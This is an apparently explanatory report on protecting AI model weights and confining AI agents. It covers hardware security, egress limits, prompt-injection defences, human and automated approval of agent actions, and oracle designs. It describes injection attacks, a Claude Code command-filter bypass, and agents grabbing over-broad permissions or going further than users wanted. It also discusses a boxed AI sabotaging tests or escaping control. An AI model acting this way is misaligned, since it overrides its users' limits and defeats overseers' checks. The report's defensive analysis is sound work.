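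Developers don't publish their security levels, so it is hard to say where they stand now. Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed in his talk that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, although the practice is declining. A laboratory that allows this doesn't meet SL2.

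Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it protects its weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4, which the company says protect the weights against non-state attackers. That is close to RAND's SL3, perhaps slightly below it, because Anthropic's policy did not cover sophisticated insiders. The company described its protection in much the same terms in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's revised policy of that month turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

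Outside assessors have mostly had to grade documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure what a company has promised in writing, and its actual security could be much better or worse.

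Nobody claims to have reached SL5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft written with engineers from several AI companies, plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that spent that much would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

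### How confidential computing works

Encryption can protect a model's weights in storage or in transit, but a chip has to calculate with the decrypted weights to run the model. On an ordinary server, an intruder who controls the operating system can read them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the strategic next step, though they disagreed about much else.

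Suppose the developer sends the battery laboratory its model as an encrypted file. In a typical design, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer has built a secret signing key into the chip. The chip has a region of memory that the rest of the server cannot read, and it encrypts whatever leaves that region.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software in the protected region. If anyone changes a single character of the software, the fingerprint changes too.
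3. The chip signs the fingerprint and sends it to a key server, a separate computer under the developer's control. This is remote attestation. The signed message includes a fresh random number from the key server, so an intruder can't reuse an old one.
4. The key server checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on its list of approved software. If so, it sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only this chip can open it.
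5. The chip decrypts the weights internally and runs the model. Only the answers come out.

Because the laboratory is air-gapped, the key server would have to be in the same building. RAND's version is stricter about the key, which should be generated inside the protected environment and never leave it.

Step 4 is an allowlist for software, but it can also help restrict actions, because the approved software could include the program that enforces the 20-action menu. If someone at the laboratory added a 21st action, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the key server would withhold the key. The developer could then hold the laboratory to the menu even though the laboratory owns the building and employs the people who maintain the machines.

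That assumes the protection works against someone with physical access to the machine, and so far it doesn't. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics processors did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that the security guarantees of commercial products still excluded such attacks. This matters most when the developer doesn't trust the customer.

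The protected region also depends on other components. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking rely on the server's main processor, so a weakness there can expose the AI chip. In April 2025, confidential computing on graphics processors did not yet cover workloads that run on many chips at once, as large models do. The protections also depend on the manufacturer, because an attacker who alters a chip in the factory can bypass all the later ones.

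Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so an approved program with a flaw still passes. RAND gives the example of a function that reads out one weight at a time. Revealing one weight is harmless, but a user can call the function for every weight in the file. Thiergart and colleagues call this kind of attack, in which permitted operations add up to a forbidden one, a composition attack, and say that current products have no mechanism against it. They see promise in running only a small set of routines whose combinations engineers have checked in advance.

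Secured hardware can also leak information through side channels. For example, the time a chip takes to answer can reveal something about what it is processing, much as Lampson's programs could signal by slowing a shared computer. RAND therefore asks that every answer take the same time at SL5.

### How long does a terabyte take to leave?

Model weights are large files, so they take time to move. An egress limit makes stealing them slower by capping how fast data can leave the system. It can work even when an intruder has defeated every other defense, provided the limit is in hardware that the intruder can't reprogram. RAND suggests, for instance, a cable with limited bandwidth.

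If the weight file is 1 TB, copying it out of the building would take about 12 days with output limited to 1 MB a second, and about 3 years at 10 kB a second. Whether a service can operate under such a limit depends on how much text it has to send out. The table compares the battery laboratory with the general assistant from the start of this report, and all its figures are assumed.

| | Battery laboratory | General assistant |
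|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Tokens per user per day | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Text sent out per day, at 4 bytes a token | 0.2 GB | 0.8 TB |
| Average rate | 2.3 kB a second | 9.3 MB a second |
| Time until the output equals the file | 5,000 days | 30 hours |
| Time if a tenth of the file is enough | 500 days | 3 hours |

The laboratory could work under the limit of 10 kB a second, with room for busy hours. The general assistant needs about a thousand times as much, and at that rate the whole file could be copied out in little more than a day. A tight egress limit is therefore practical for a narrow service but not for a mass one.

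The last row is there because a thief may not need the entire file. The weights often still work well when compressed to 4 bits each, and in many models a portion of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities. RAND advises developers to assume the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the real one. This also matters for insiders. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each take out 1 GB a month, from perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove 1 TB, and all 50 together would need 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the file is enough.

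Even the laboratory's output exceeds RAND's example of a cap for SL4, which is 5% of the size of the weights per year. The laboratory sends out 73 GB a year, about 7% of the full file and 73% of the effective size. But no scientist reads 50,000 tokens (about 37,000 words) a day. Most of that text would be the model's intermediate reasoning, which Thiergart and colleagues propose removing before the answers leave the secured machines. If 2,000 tokens per scientist remained each day, the yearly total would be about 3 GB, or 3% of the effective size. The company behind the general assistant can't reduce its output much this way, because it sells the text.

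It could instead divide the service among 1,000 separate enclosures, each holding its own copy of the weights and sending out only 0.8 GB a day. An intruder in one enclosure would then need 1,250 days to remove the file. But the enclosures would probably all run the same software and share its flaws. An intruder who controlled all 1,000 could take a different slice of the file from each and have the whole file in 30 hours.

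RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The calculation suggests that both sides could be right about different services. An egress limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk or a competitor from training an imitation on the model's answers. It would also lose its value if much smaller models became dangerous, as both RAND and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge.

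Anthropic has used egress controls since May 2025. According to Anthropic, these limit the rate of outbound traffic, and its security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. The company hoped eventually to set the limits low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before being noticed, which implies that the initial limits were higher. It also reported that the preparation was useful in itself, because staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why before they could impose the limits.

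### An air gap that reaches the office

Thiergart and colleagues' design partly answers Steven Adler's objection that an air gap would force researchers to move into the data centres. Their air-gapped network can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco. The sites are joined by encrypted links, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers. The network contains "weight enclaves", small groups of machines that hold the weights, run only approved software and have a hard limit on outgoing data. Experiments that AI models carry out themselves run outside the enclaves.

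The researchers could stay in California, but they would work in something like a government room for classified material, with shielded construction, guarded double doors and no wireless devices. Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and transfers too large for the egress limit have to travel on encrypted disks. These rules might be unworkable for developers that spread one training run over several distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether anyone can secure the long-distance links between sites against a capable state. The draft treats a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

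### Chips that enforce rules

With confidential computing, a key server controls whether a chip receives the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the enforcement beside the chip. In this design, usually called flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose processor called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt the data, sign statements about what the chip has done, or block an operation that breaks a rule.

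If someone drills into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses and ruin the chip. The rules themselves can change. The guarantee processor might, for example, require a software update every three months and stop the AI chip if none arrives. Depending on the arrangement, the owner could set the rules, or a group of governments could. (The use of such chips to check agreements between competitors comes up later.)

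The most relevant rule for constrained deployment concerns the weights. A flexHEG could encrypt a model before it leaves the device, so that only certain other flexHEGs can decrypt it, and only with specified safeguards switched on. A developer could then send the battery laboratory a model that ran only there and only with its menu. A thief who copied the file couldn't read it. Petrie and colleagues emphasise that the user benefits too, because the developer can't see what the user asks.

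The scheme protects a model only if its unencrypted weights never reach an ordinary chip. It also needs an enclosure that can withstand a prolonged attack by a hostile government, which would be hard to build. Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2025 that some version was technically feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be.

### Can a proof replace approval?

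Both of these designs still depend on someone judging that a program is safe. The hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 would instead run a program only if it could verify a mathematical proof that the program meets a stated specification. Checking a proof is routine even though finding one can be extremely hard, so an AI that nobody trusts could write both the program and the proof, as with the contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on mathematics because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible.

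Some of the rules for the battery laboratory fit this scheme well. "The program never sends out more than 10 kB a second" is a statement about software, and engineers can already prove such statements about small programs. The rule "No answer ever helps anyone to make a weapon" fits less well, because whether it holds depends on chemistry, on who reads the answer and on what the reader already knows.

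Critics object that most catastrophes involve the second sort. Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply their method to chemical synthesis, and a synthesis machine could carry a proof that it never makes anything on a list of known poisons. But proving that a new substance is harmless would require an exact model of the human body, which doesn't exist. Even the rule about 10 kB has gaps in practice. The proof covers the program, and perhaps a formal model of the chip, but not a technician bribed to carry out a disk. Bribery, extortion and planted job candidates are all on RAND's list.

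Omohundro's answer relies on the fallback he proposed in 2013, a machine that shuts itself down when conditions around it go outside tight limits. The designers don't have to predict everything an attacker could try, because the proof only has to hold within those limits. A flexHEG enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it works on the same principle.

This is a good reply for a chip in a sealed box. The designers are left with the smaller problem of showing that the sensors detect every kind of interference, which they would have to do by experiment because it can't be proved. The reply doesn't help much with drones or general assistants, whose purpose is to act outside the box. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with military drones, where the chip could prove which behavioural limits were installed but somebody might replace the chip in a conflict. The dispute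 is therefore partly about scope. Proofs can make a memory barrier or an egress limit much more reliable, but they can't establish that what passes through the limit is harmless.

### What exists in late 2026

Developers can already use egress limits and signed software and buy chips with some confidential computing, subject to the gaps above. FlexHEGs that could withstand attacks by a state exist only as designs, as does general-purpose hardware that requires a proof before it runs a program.

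Anthropic's experiments fall between the two groups. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments for air-gapped work and run real workloads in them to measure lost productivity. The prototypes lacked matching physical security because the company prioritized other work. It now plans to deploy systems that run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". Running a finished model is the easier case, as it was for the battery laboratory.

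Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that an intruder, or another AI, had swapped the model or tampered with its answers. As part of the project, the company began signing all the text its models send within its own systems, and the signatures have so far caught one harmless glitch.

The chips will take longer because, as Thiergart and colleagues warn, hardware security features need years of development, and an AI company has to negotiate them with the manufacturer before the chip's architecture is fixed. Their target of 2028 or 2029 therefore depends partly on decisions that chip designers are already making.

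## How does a restricted action set work, and what does it cost?

Secured hardware can limit the battery laboratory to its 20-action menu, but somebody still has to decide which actions to include. Most practical work on this question comes from people who build ordinary business agents, such as email assistants and customer-service chatbots. They took it up mainly to defend against prompt injection.

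In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a spam email containing "forward this inbox to the address below". An agent asked only for a summary may obey the instruction, because the model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness of language models. Restricting the action set doesn't fix this weakness, but it limits what a fooled agent can do. Many of the same limits would hold against a model that misbehaves without any attacker.

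Restrictions also block some legitimate work. Researchers often measure both effects with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks using email, a bank account, a workplace chat service and travel bookings. In some runs, the material the agent reads contains instructions planted as an attack. The benchmark records the share of users' tasks that the agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed.

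### A fixed menu

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build a restricted agent. In the most restrictive, the action-selector, the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the result. A shop's chatbot might have three actions, which fetch a link to the customer's last order, the page for changing a password, or the page for changing payment details. Because the model never receives the results, an instruction hidden in the shop's data can't reach it. A customer could still manipulate the model into choosing the wrong action, but only from those three.

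Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the drawbacks of a menu but give no completion rates. A furniture shop's customers mostly ask for the same few things, so the menu would wrongly block only the occasional unforeseen request. For an assistant that organises files on a computer, they thought a menu would lose most of the benefit of using a language model, because programmers would have to anticipate each request, such as "find all my tax documents", and write a command for it.

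The laboratory's restricted action set is looser than an action-selector because its model reads archived papers and test results before choosing the next step. If someone planted an instruction in one of those papers, the model might queue the wrong experiment, but it still couldn't send an email.

### What ten choices can convey

One measure of how tightly a menu restricts a model is how much information the model can pass through it. A choice among 20 actions carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so ten choices carry at most about 43 bits. With that, a model could leak a 13-digit number, which is long enough for a telephone number but too short for a chemical recipe. In a free answer of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, for a total of up to about 8,300. Readable prose carries well below that maximum, but still far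 more than 43 bits.

The 43-bit figure assumes that no action needs further input. But the laboratory's archive search needs a search phrase, and ten tokens of text can carry up to 166 bits, nearly four times as much as all ten choices together. To keep to 43 bits, the laboratory would have to replace the phrase with a fixed list of topics and do the same for every other action that takes input, including any that returns written answers.

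Even then, ten choices from 20 actions allow 20¹⁰ sequences, or about 10¹³. A reviewer who checked one per second would need roughly 325,000 years. Reviewing the 20 actions separately is easy, but actions that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only find and move files. A prompt injection could make it move sensitive files to a public network drive. At the laboratory, one experiment might leave solvent in a vessel that the next one heats.

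The number of bits is also a poor measure of how much harm an action can do. Releasing a payment of 5 million euros is a yes-or-no choice, so it takes one bit. An order for the wrong chemical takes 4.3 bits if it is one of the 20 actions. A low bit count is good evidence that a model can't leak much, but somebody also has to restrict the payee, the amount or the temperature to limit what its permitted actions can do.

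### An allowlist with limits on the details

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a system that restricts an agent's actions by checking both the tool the agent wants to use and the arguments, or details, it supplies. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules let the agent only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent therefore needs permission to read messages, look up the account name and post. Once it has looked up the name, the rules narrow so that it can post only to that account.

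One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so an ordinary program blocks the attempt and returns the reason to the agent. The agent then posts the summary and finishes its task.

A language model writes these rules and updates them during the work, and an injection might manipulate that model too. Progent therefore passes every proposed update to a solver, a program that checks by logic whether the new rules permit anything the old ones didn't. Updates that only remove permissions take effect at once, while any that add permissions need approval. This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, whatever either model outputs.

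Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as before. In these tests, the system approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a careful user would have had little to review.

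An allowlist that names tools but ignores how they are used does worse on both task completion and security. It must either block a whole tool that the task may need or permit everything the tool can do. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that when a model drew up such a list from the user's request, task completion fell from 79.0% to 72.4% and successful attacks fell from 25.2% to 4.2%.

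The guarantee is only as good as the rules and the program that applies them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that appeared in March 2026. When the agent joined two commands with "&&", the tool checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands. Even without such a fault, an agent that isn't allowed to open a file directly can often open it with one line of Python. Rules about the text of commands are therefore unreliable if the agent can also run code.

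People also leave gaps in the rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested another enforcement system on 609 task-attack pairs, and 18 of the attacks succeeded. In four of those, nobody had listed the harmful combination of actions as forbidden.

### Permissions that depend on where the data came from

Some tasks require an agent to send email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once the agent has permission to do so, a prompt injection can make it send confidential data in a plausible message. A rule about tools can't prevent this unless it also accounts for where the message's contents came from.

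CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models, building on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. A planning model has the tools and never reads untrusted text, which goes to a reading model without tools. If a user says, "Send today's schedule to my boss, John Doe," the planning model writes a short program before anything untrusted comes in. The program fetches the calendar, has the reading model format it and emails the result to John. The system labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels before every tool call.

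A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient or start a new action, because the program is already fixed, but it can still change the text John receives. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what the reading model returns. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, a separate copy of the model can read each file and answer only yes or no, so a malicious file can at worst be mistaken for an invoice.

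This separation assumes the planning model is trustworthy. If that model had its own aims, it could write a harmful program, and only a rule about the tools or destinations would stop it.

According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Seven points seems a modest loss for protection that holds even if the reading model is completely fooled. Later systems with similar aims have lost much more. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compared several restrictions on the same agent, including the allowlist of tools described above.

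| Restriction | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 56.9% | 25.2% |
| Allowlist of tools | 72.4% | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Rules about the origin of each detail | 57.3% | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| Strict information-flow policy | 32.2% | 31.0% | 1.0% |

The strict policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted. For example, an agent must read an invoice to learn the amount, but after reading it, the agent may not pay. The rules about origin can allow the payment, depending on whether the user requested one and whether the payee came from an acceptable source. Under these rules, the agent completed 25 percentage points more of its tasks than under the strict policy, with about the same protection.

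*Language-Based Agent Control* gives some evidence that newer models are little or no better at completing tasks under the restrictions than GPT-4o, the 2024 model used in that comparison. It tested four much newer models in ELBA, a system in which an agent can alternate between reading and acting but loses permissions when it reads untrusted data. Even without ELBA's rules, the models resisted every standard AgentDojo attack on the Slack tasks. The experimenters then imitated a far better attacker by forcing the part of the system that read an injection to obey it. Up to 42% of these injections succeeded without the rules, depending on the model, and none of the 735 succeeded with them, but the rules reduced the share of users' tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

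ELBA also completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their rules, so CaMeL can't have completed much more than half of them. CaMeL's seven-point loss is therefore a poor guide to how much performance such a system would lose on other tasks or under other rules. AgentDojo's tasks are also short. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that plans for them needed only 4.9 tool calls on average. A plan written in advance is harder to follow when the work is longer and less predictable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which gives this sort of protection a formally verified basis, found that developers had to relax it for certain classes of task.

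When the rules match the job, though, enforcing them can help. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also tested customer-service agents for an airline, and their success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% when a program enforced the airline's own rules. Almost all of the gain came from cases where the program blocked something, presumably because an agent that learned why it couldn't take a forbidden step tried a permitted one. In a test with drug-safety agents, enforcement cut the number of unauthorised database queries from 40 to zero. The agents still answered correctly in all 15 trials, but took 67 seconds per trial instead of 59.

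The drawbacks of a restricted action set thus seem to depend largely on how well someone can describe the job beforehand. An airline has a written refund policy, and the battery laboratory has 20 actions. But the user of a general assistant may not know what the task involves until the agent is halfway through it.

### Two out of three

Meta's rule gives developers a simpler test. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

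- it processes untrusted material;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An injection that steals data needs all three properties, because it has to enter the agent, reach private data and send that data out. Meta's hypothetical email assistant could therefore read messages only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, normally by a person who approves its actions. Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical products and doesn't measure how many tasks they could still complete under it.

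The laboratory's model arguably has all three, since it reads papers by outsiders, sees confidential results and queues experiments. It still satisfies the rule because a human technician carries out each experiment and can refuse. A general assistant that browses the web, reads its owner's email and replies on its own violates the rule.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, so an agent that reads only trusted files can delete the wrong one and still comply.

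### Approval by a person

Under the loosest design, the agent may attempt almost anything if someone approves each action first. In principle, it can complete any task that an unrestricted agent can, though more slowly. The design's protection depends entirely on how carefully people read the requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned in 2025 that tired or overloaded people would approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive person could miss data encoded in invisible characters.

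Claude Code originally worked this way, asking its users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans properly and tend to approve individual commands without much checking.

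Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. But the decline over a session would be worrying even if real users caught more of these commands overall.

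Careful review can work. Shi and colleagues had people examine Progent's initial rules and every expansion of them, and no attack succeeded. Those reviewers saw a few real changes in permission, whereas a Claude Code user might see hundreds of routine commands a day. If an allowlist handles the routine actions, people have fewer requests to review and more reason to read each one.

Anthropic instead replaced most of the requests with an automated reviewer. In "auto mode", a second model uses the user's messages and the agent's commands to judge each potentially harmful action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. This mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers on 14 August. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and a person caught something it had missed only six times.

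Automated review is probably safer than relying on a person who has stopped reading the approval requests, but it doesn't guarantee safety. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the automated reviewer let 17% through. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

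Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which gives a rough idea of how much constant approval slows work. But Anthropic is promoting the feature, and the people who adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

### How permissions grow

An action set that starts out tight can be much looser a year later. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in 1975, as *SkillScope* (2026) recounts, but ordinary software still rarely meets it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Unused permissions cause no trouble in normal use, so people have little reason to remove them.

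Agents add to the temptation because they are more useful when they can do more. A developer who grants too little has to deal with interruptions and complaints, while the cost of granting too much appears only when something goes wrong. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let the tool run certain commands without asking. About 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off altogether. (Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on.)

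Models also tend to use broader permissions than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six tools for each of 544 simulated tasks. Three tools had narrow permissions and three had broad ones, but any of the six could do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, a model could use a tool that only read calendars or one that could also reach email and files. Six models used a tool with broad permissions in more than 30% of tasks, and the worst did so in 64.9%. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did so in less than 10%.

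Agents chose broad tools more often after narrow ones failed. The experiment sometimes returned a connection error when an agent tried a narrow tool, although other narrow tools were still available. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. People under pressure make the same choice when they grant an agent broad access to get past an error message. Anthropic describes a real case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

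Agents can widen their own access. People routinely grant phone apps more permissions than the apps need, and *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) notes that agents operating a phone treat permission requests as obstacles to get past to continue the task.

The smallest sufficient set isn't always clear. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft publishes for its online services. For about 30% of tasks, two or more sets were each sufficient, and none was a subset of another. Microsoft's scale of permission levels doesn't help much in choosing between them, since it puts one permission that reaches 11 functions on the same level as another that reaches 355.

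*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. Companies have usually given employees permissions by role, because nobody could adjust a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions each time and withdraw them afterwards. The agent can't misuse a password it never receives, however clever it is. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the task description may be ambiguous, or that an attacker may have written part of it to obtain broader access.

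The battery laboratory has less of this problem because its tasks are similar from day to day. Adding a tool for running short Python scripts, which scientists might want for plotting their results, would widen its menu the most. The menu would then have only 21 entries, but the model could attempt almost anything the server's sandbox permits. If the key server checks the menu, the laboratory needs the developer's approval for this change, and the developer can offer a plotting tool instead.

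## Can a confined system be both safe and useful?

The battery laboratory can reject the Python tool and keep its menu at 20 actions. But some critics think no menu would solve the laboratory's problem, because a system confined tightly enough to be safe is too confined to be useful. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* makes this argument step by step.

Developers could make an AI harmless by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but then it couldn't cure cancer. An AI is useful only if its output changes something in the world, and any channel that allows this also allows changes that nobody wants. Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, who uses its answers to build technology that people couldn't have invented. She will have to carry out many steps she doesn't understand, so the AI can act in the world through her.

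Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Alice acts as the AI's hands even if it never manipulates her, because she can't check the plans she is carrying out. People often take this as the narrower claim that a clever AI could talk Alice into anything, which Yudkowsky and Soares also think is probably true.

*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* (If Anyone Builds It) adds that a task can sound narrow and still need broad abilities. Years ago, senior people in AI suggested that a very persuasive AI could talk the world's politicians into banning dangerous AI development. It would "just" talk, so it would need no robots or biology laboratory. But to change a wary politician's mind, the AI would have to predict how people react to what it says and steer them towards an unlikely result. It could apply the same abilities to other problems, including how to escape its operators'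 control. Yudkowsky and Soares compare overlooking this to training an AI to drive red cars and then being surprised that it can drive blue ones.

### Trying the argument on a battery

People disagree about how much an AI's output must change the world to count as useful. Yudkowsky and Soares want a use of AI that would stop other developers from destroying the world with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Even a machine that only proves theorems falls short of that standard. A trusted program could check each proof, so people would need little contact with the AI's output. But in *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theorem would stop the next developer's AI, and nobody has given a good answer. The machine couldn't simply prove that an AI is safe to use, because that isn't a mathematical statement. A worldwide ban on every other kind of AI might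 work, but the protection would then come from the ban rather than the theorem prover.

A better battery also fails this standard, but it would still be very valuable to the people who make and buy batteries. A laboratory with ordinary ambitions can therefore accept this part of the argument and continue its work.

Any useful channel can carry harm, but some can carry far more than others. If the laboratory's model picks a bad experiment, a technician mixes a few millilitres of the wrong liquid, and the worst likely outcome is a fire in a fume cupboard. A general assistant that can run code and send email could do damage on many computers at once. Safety comes in degrees, which is why laboratories keep quantities small. *If Anyone Builds It* treats safety as all or nothing when it warns developers that by letting an AI affect the world "you lose the safety in the process".

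The laboratory's scientists are also better placed than Alice, because they don't have to understand why an electrolyte works to find out whether it does. They can charge and discharge a cell 1,000 times and measure its remaining capacity. But this check covers only the conditions somebody thought to test, and it can miss rare faults. If a new design makes one cell in 10,000 catch fire, a laboratory that tests 1,000 cells has about a 10% chance of seeing even one fire, while a manufacturer that sells a million cells should expect about 100. An honest mistake could cause such a fault, and manufacturers have long experience of looking for faults of this kind. A system trying to cause harm could do worse, by choosing a design that fails only after 1,500 cycles or only at a temperature the laboratory never tries.

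Experiments are therefore much better at catching mistakes than at catching sabotage. The size of the gap depends on the product. An electrolyte is a mixture of a few substances in known proportions, which leaves little room to hide anything, while a chip with a billion transistors or an engineered bacterium leaves plenty.

The concern about general abilities applies most strongly to the laboratory. Its model has the same weights as the general assistant, so the menu limits the model's actions but not what it can work out. If the sandbox and the menu both failed, the laboratory would have an unrestricted general assistant on its servers. To avoid that, it would need a different model that was good at electrolytes and bad at nearly everything else.

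### Oracles

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracles, AIs that only answer questions, in their 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*. They chose oracles because controlling a superintelligent AI in general had proved harder than expected, but found that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges". LessWrong's *Oracle AI* lists some of the topics they covered, including physical security, social engineering by the oracle, and which questions are safe to ask.

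One difficulty is that an oracle still has something like a goal. Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* describes the argument that picking the few correct beliefs out of many incorrect ones is itself a goal-directed search. If the goal is accurate prediction, an oracle can achieve it by changing the world to match its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with much freedom in how it phrases answers may well choose words that make a prediction come true. But someone who asks about future risks wants a warning that helps people prevent what it predicts.

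*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) examines whether a confined system can be both safe and useful under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle can have any level of intelligence, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release brings it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would always give such an answer, so the paper proposes two designs that would not.

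In one of them, the counterfactual oracle, only answers that nobody reads can earn a reward. Suppose the laboratory asks how many charging cycles a new electrolyte will last. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and then the scientists read its answer. But once in a while, at random, the system hides the answer. A technician tests the electrolyte anyway, and an automatic program scores the prediction. The reward is

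R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest estimate gets the best score on average. A common one is S = −(F − o)². Its average works out as −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)², where E[F] is the mean of the possible results and Var(F) is their spread. A hidden answer can't affect either, so the oracle does best by setting o equal to E[F]. A manipulative answer works only if somebody reads it, and an answer that somebody reads earns nothing.

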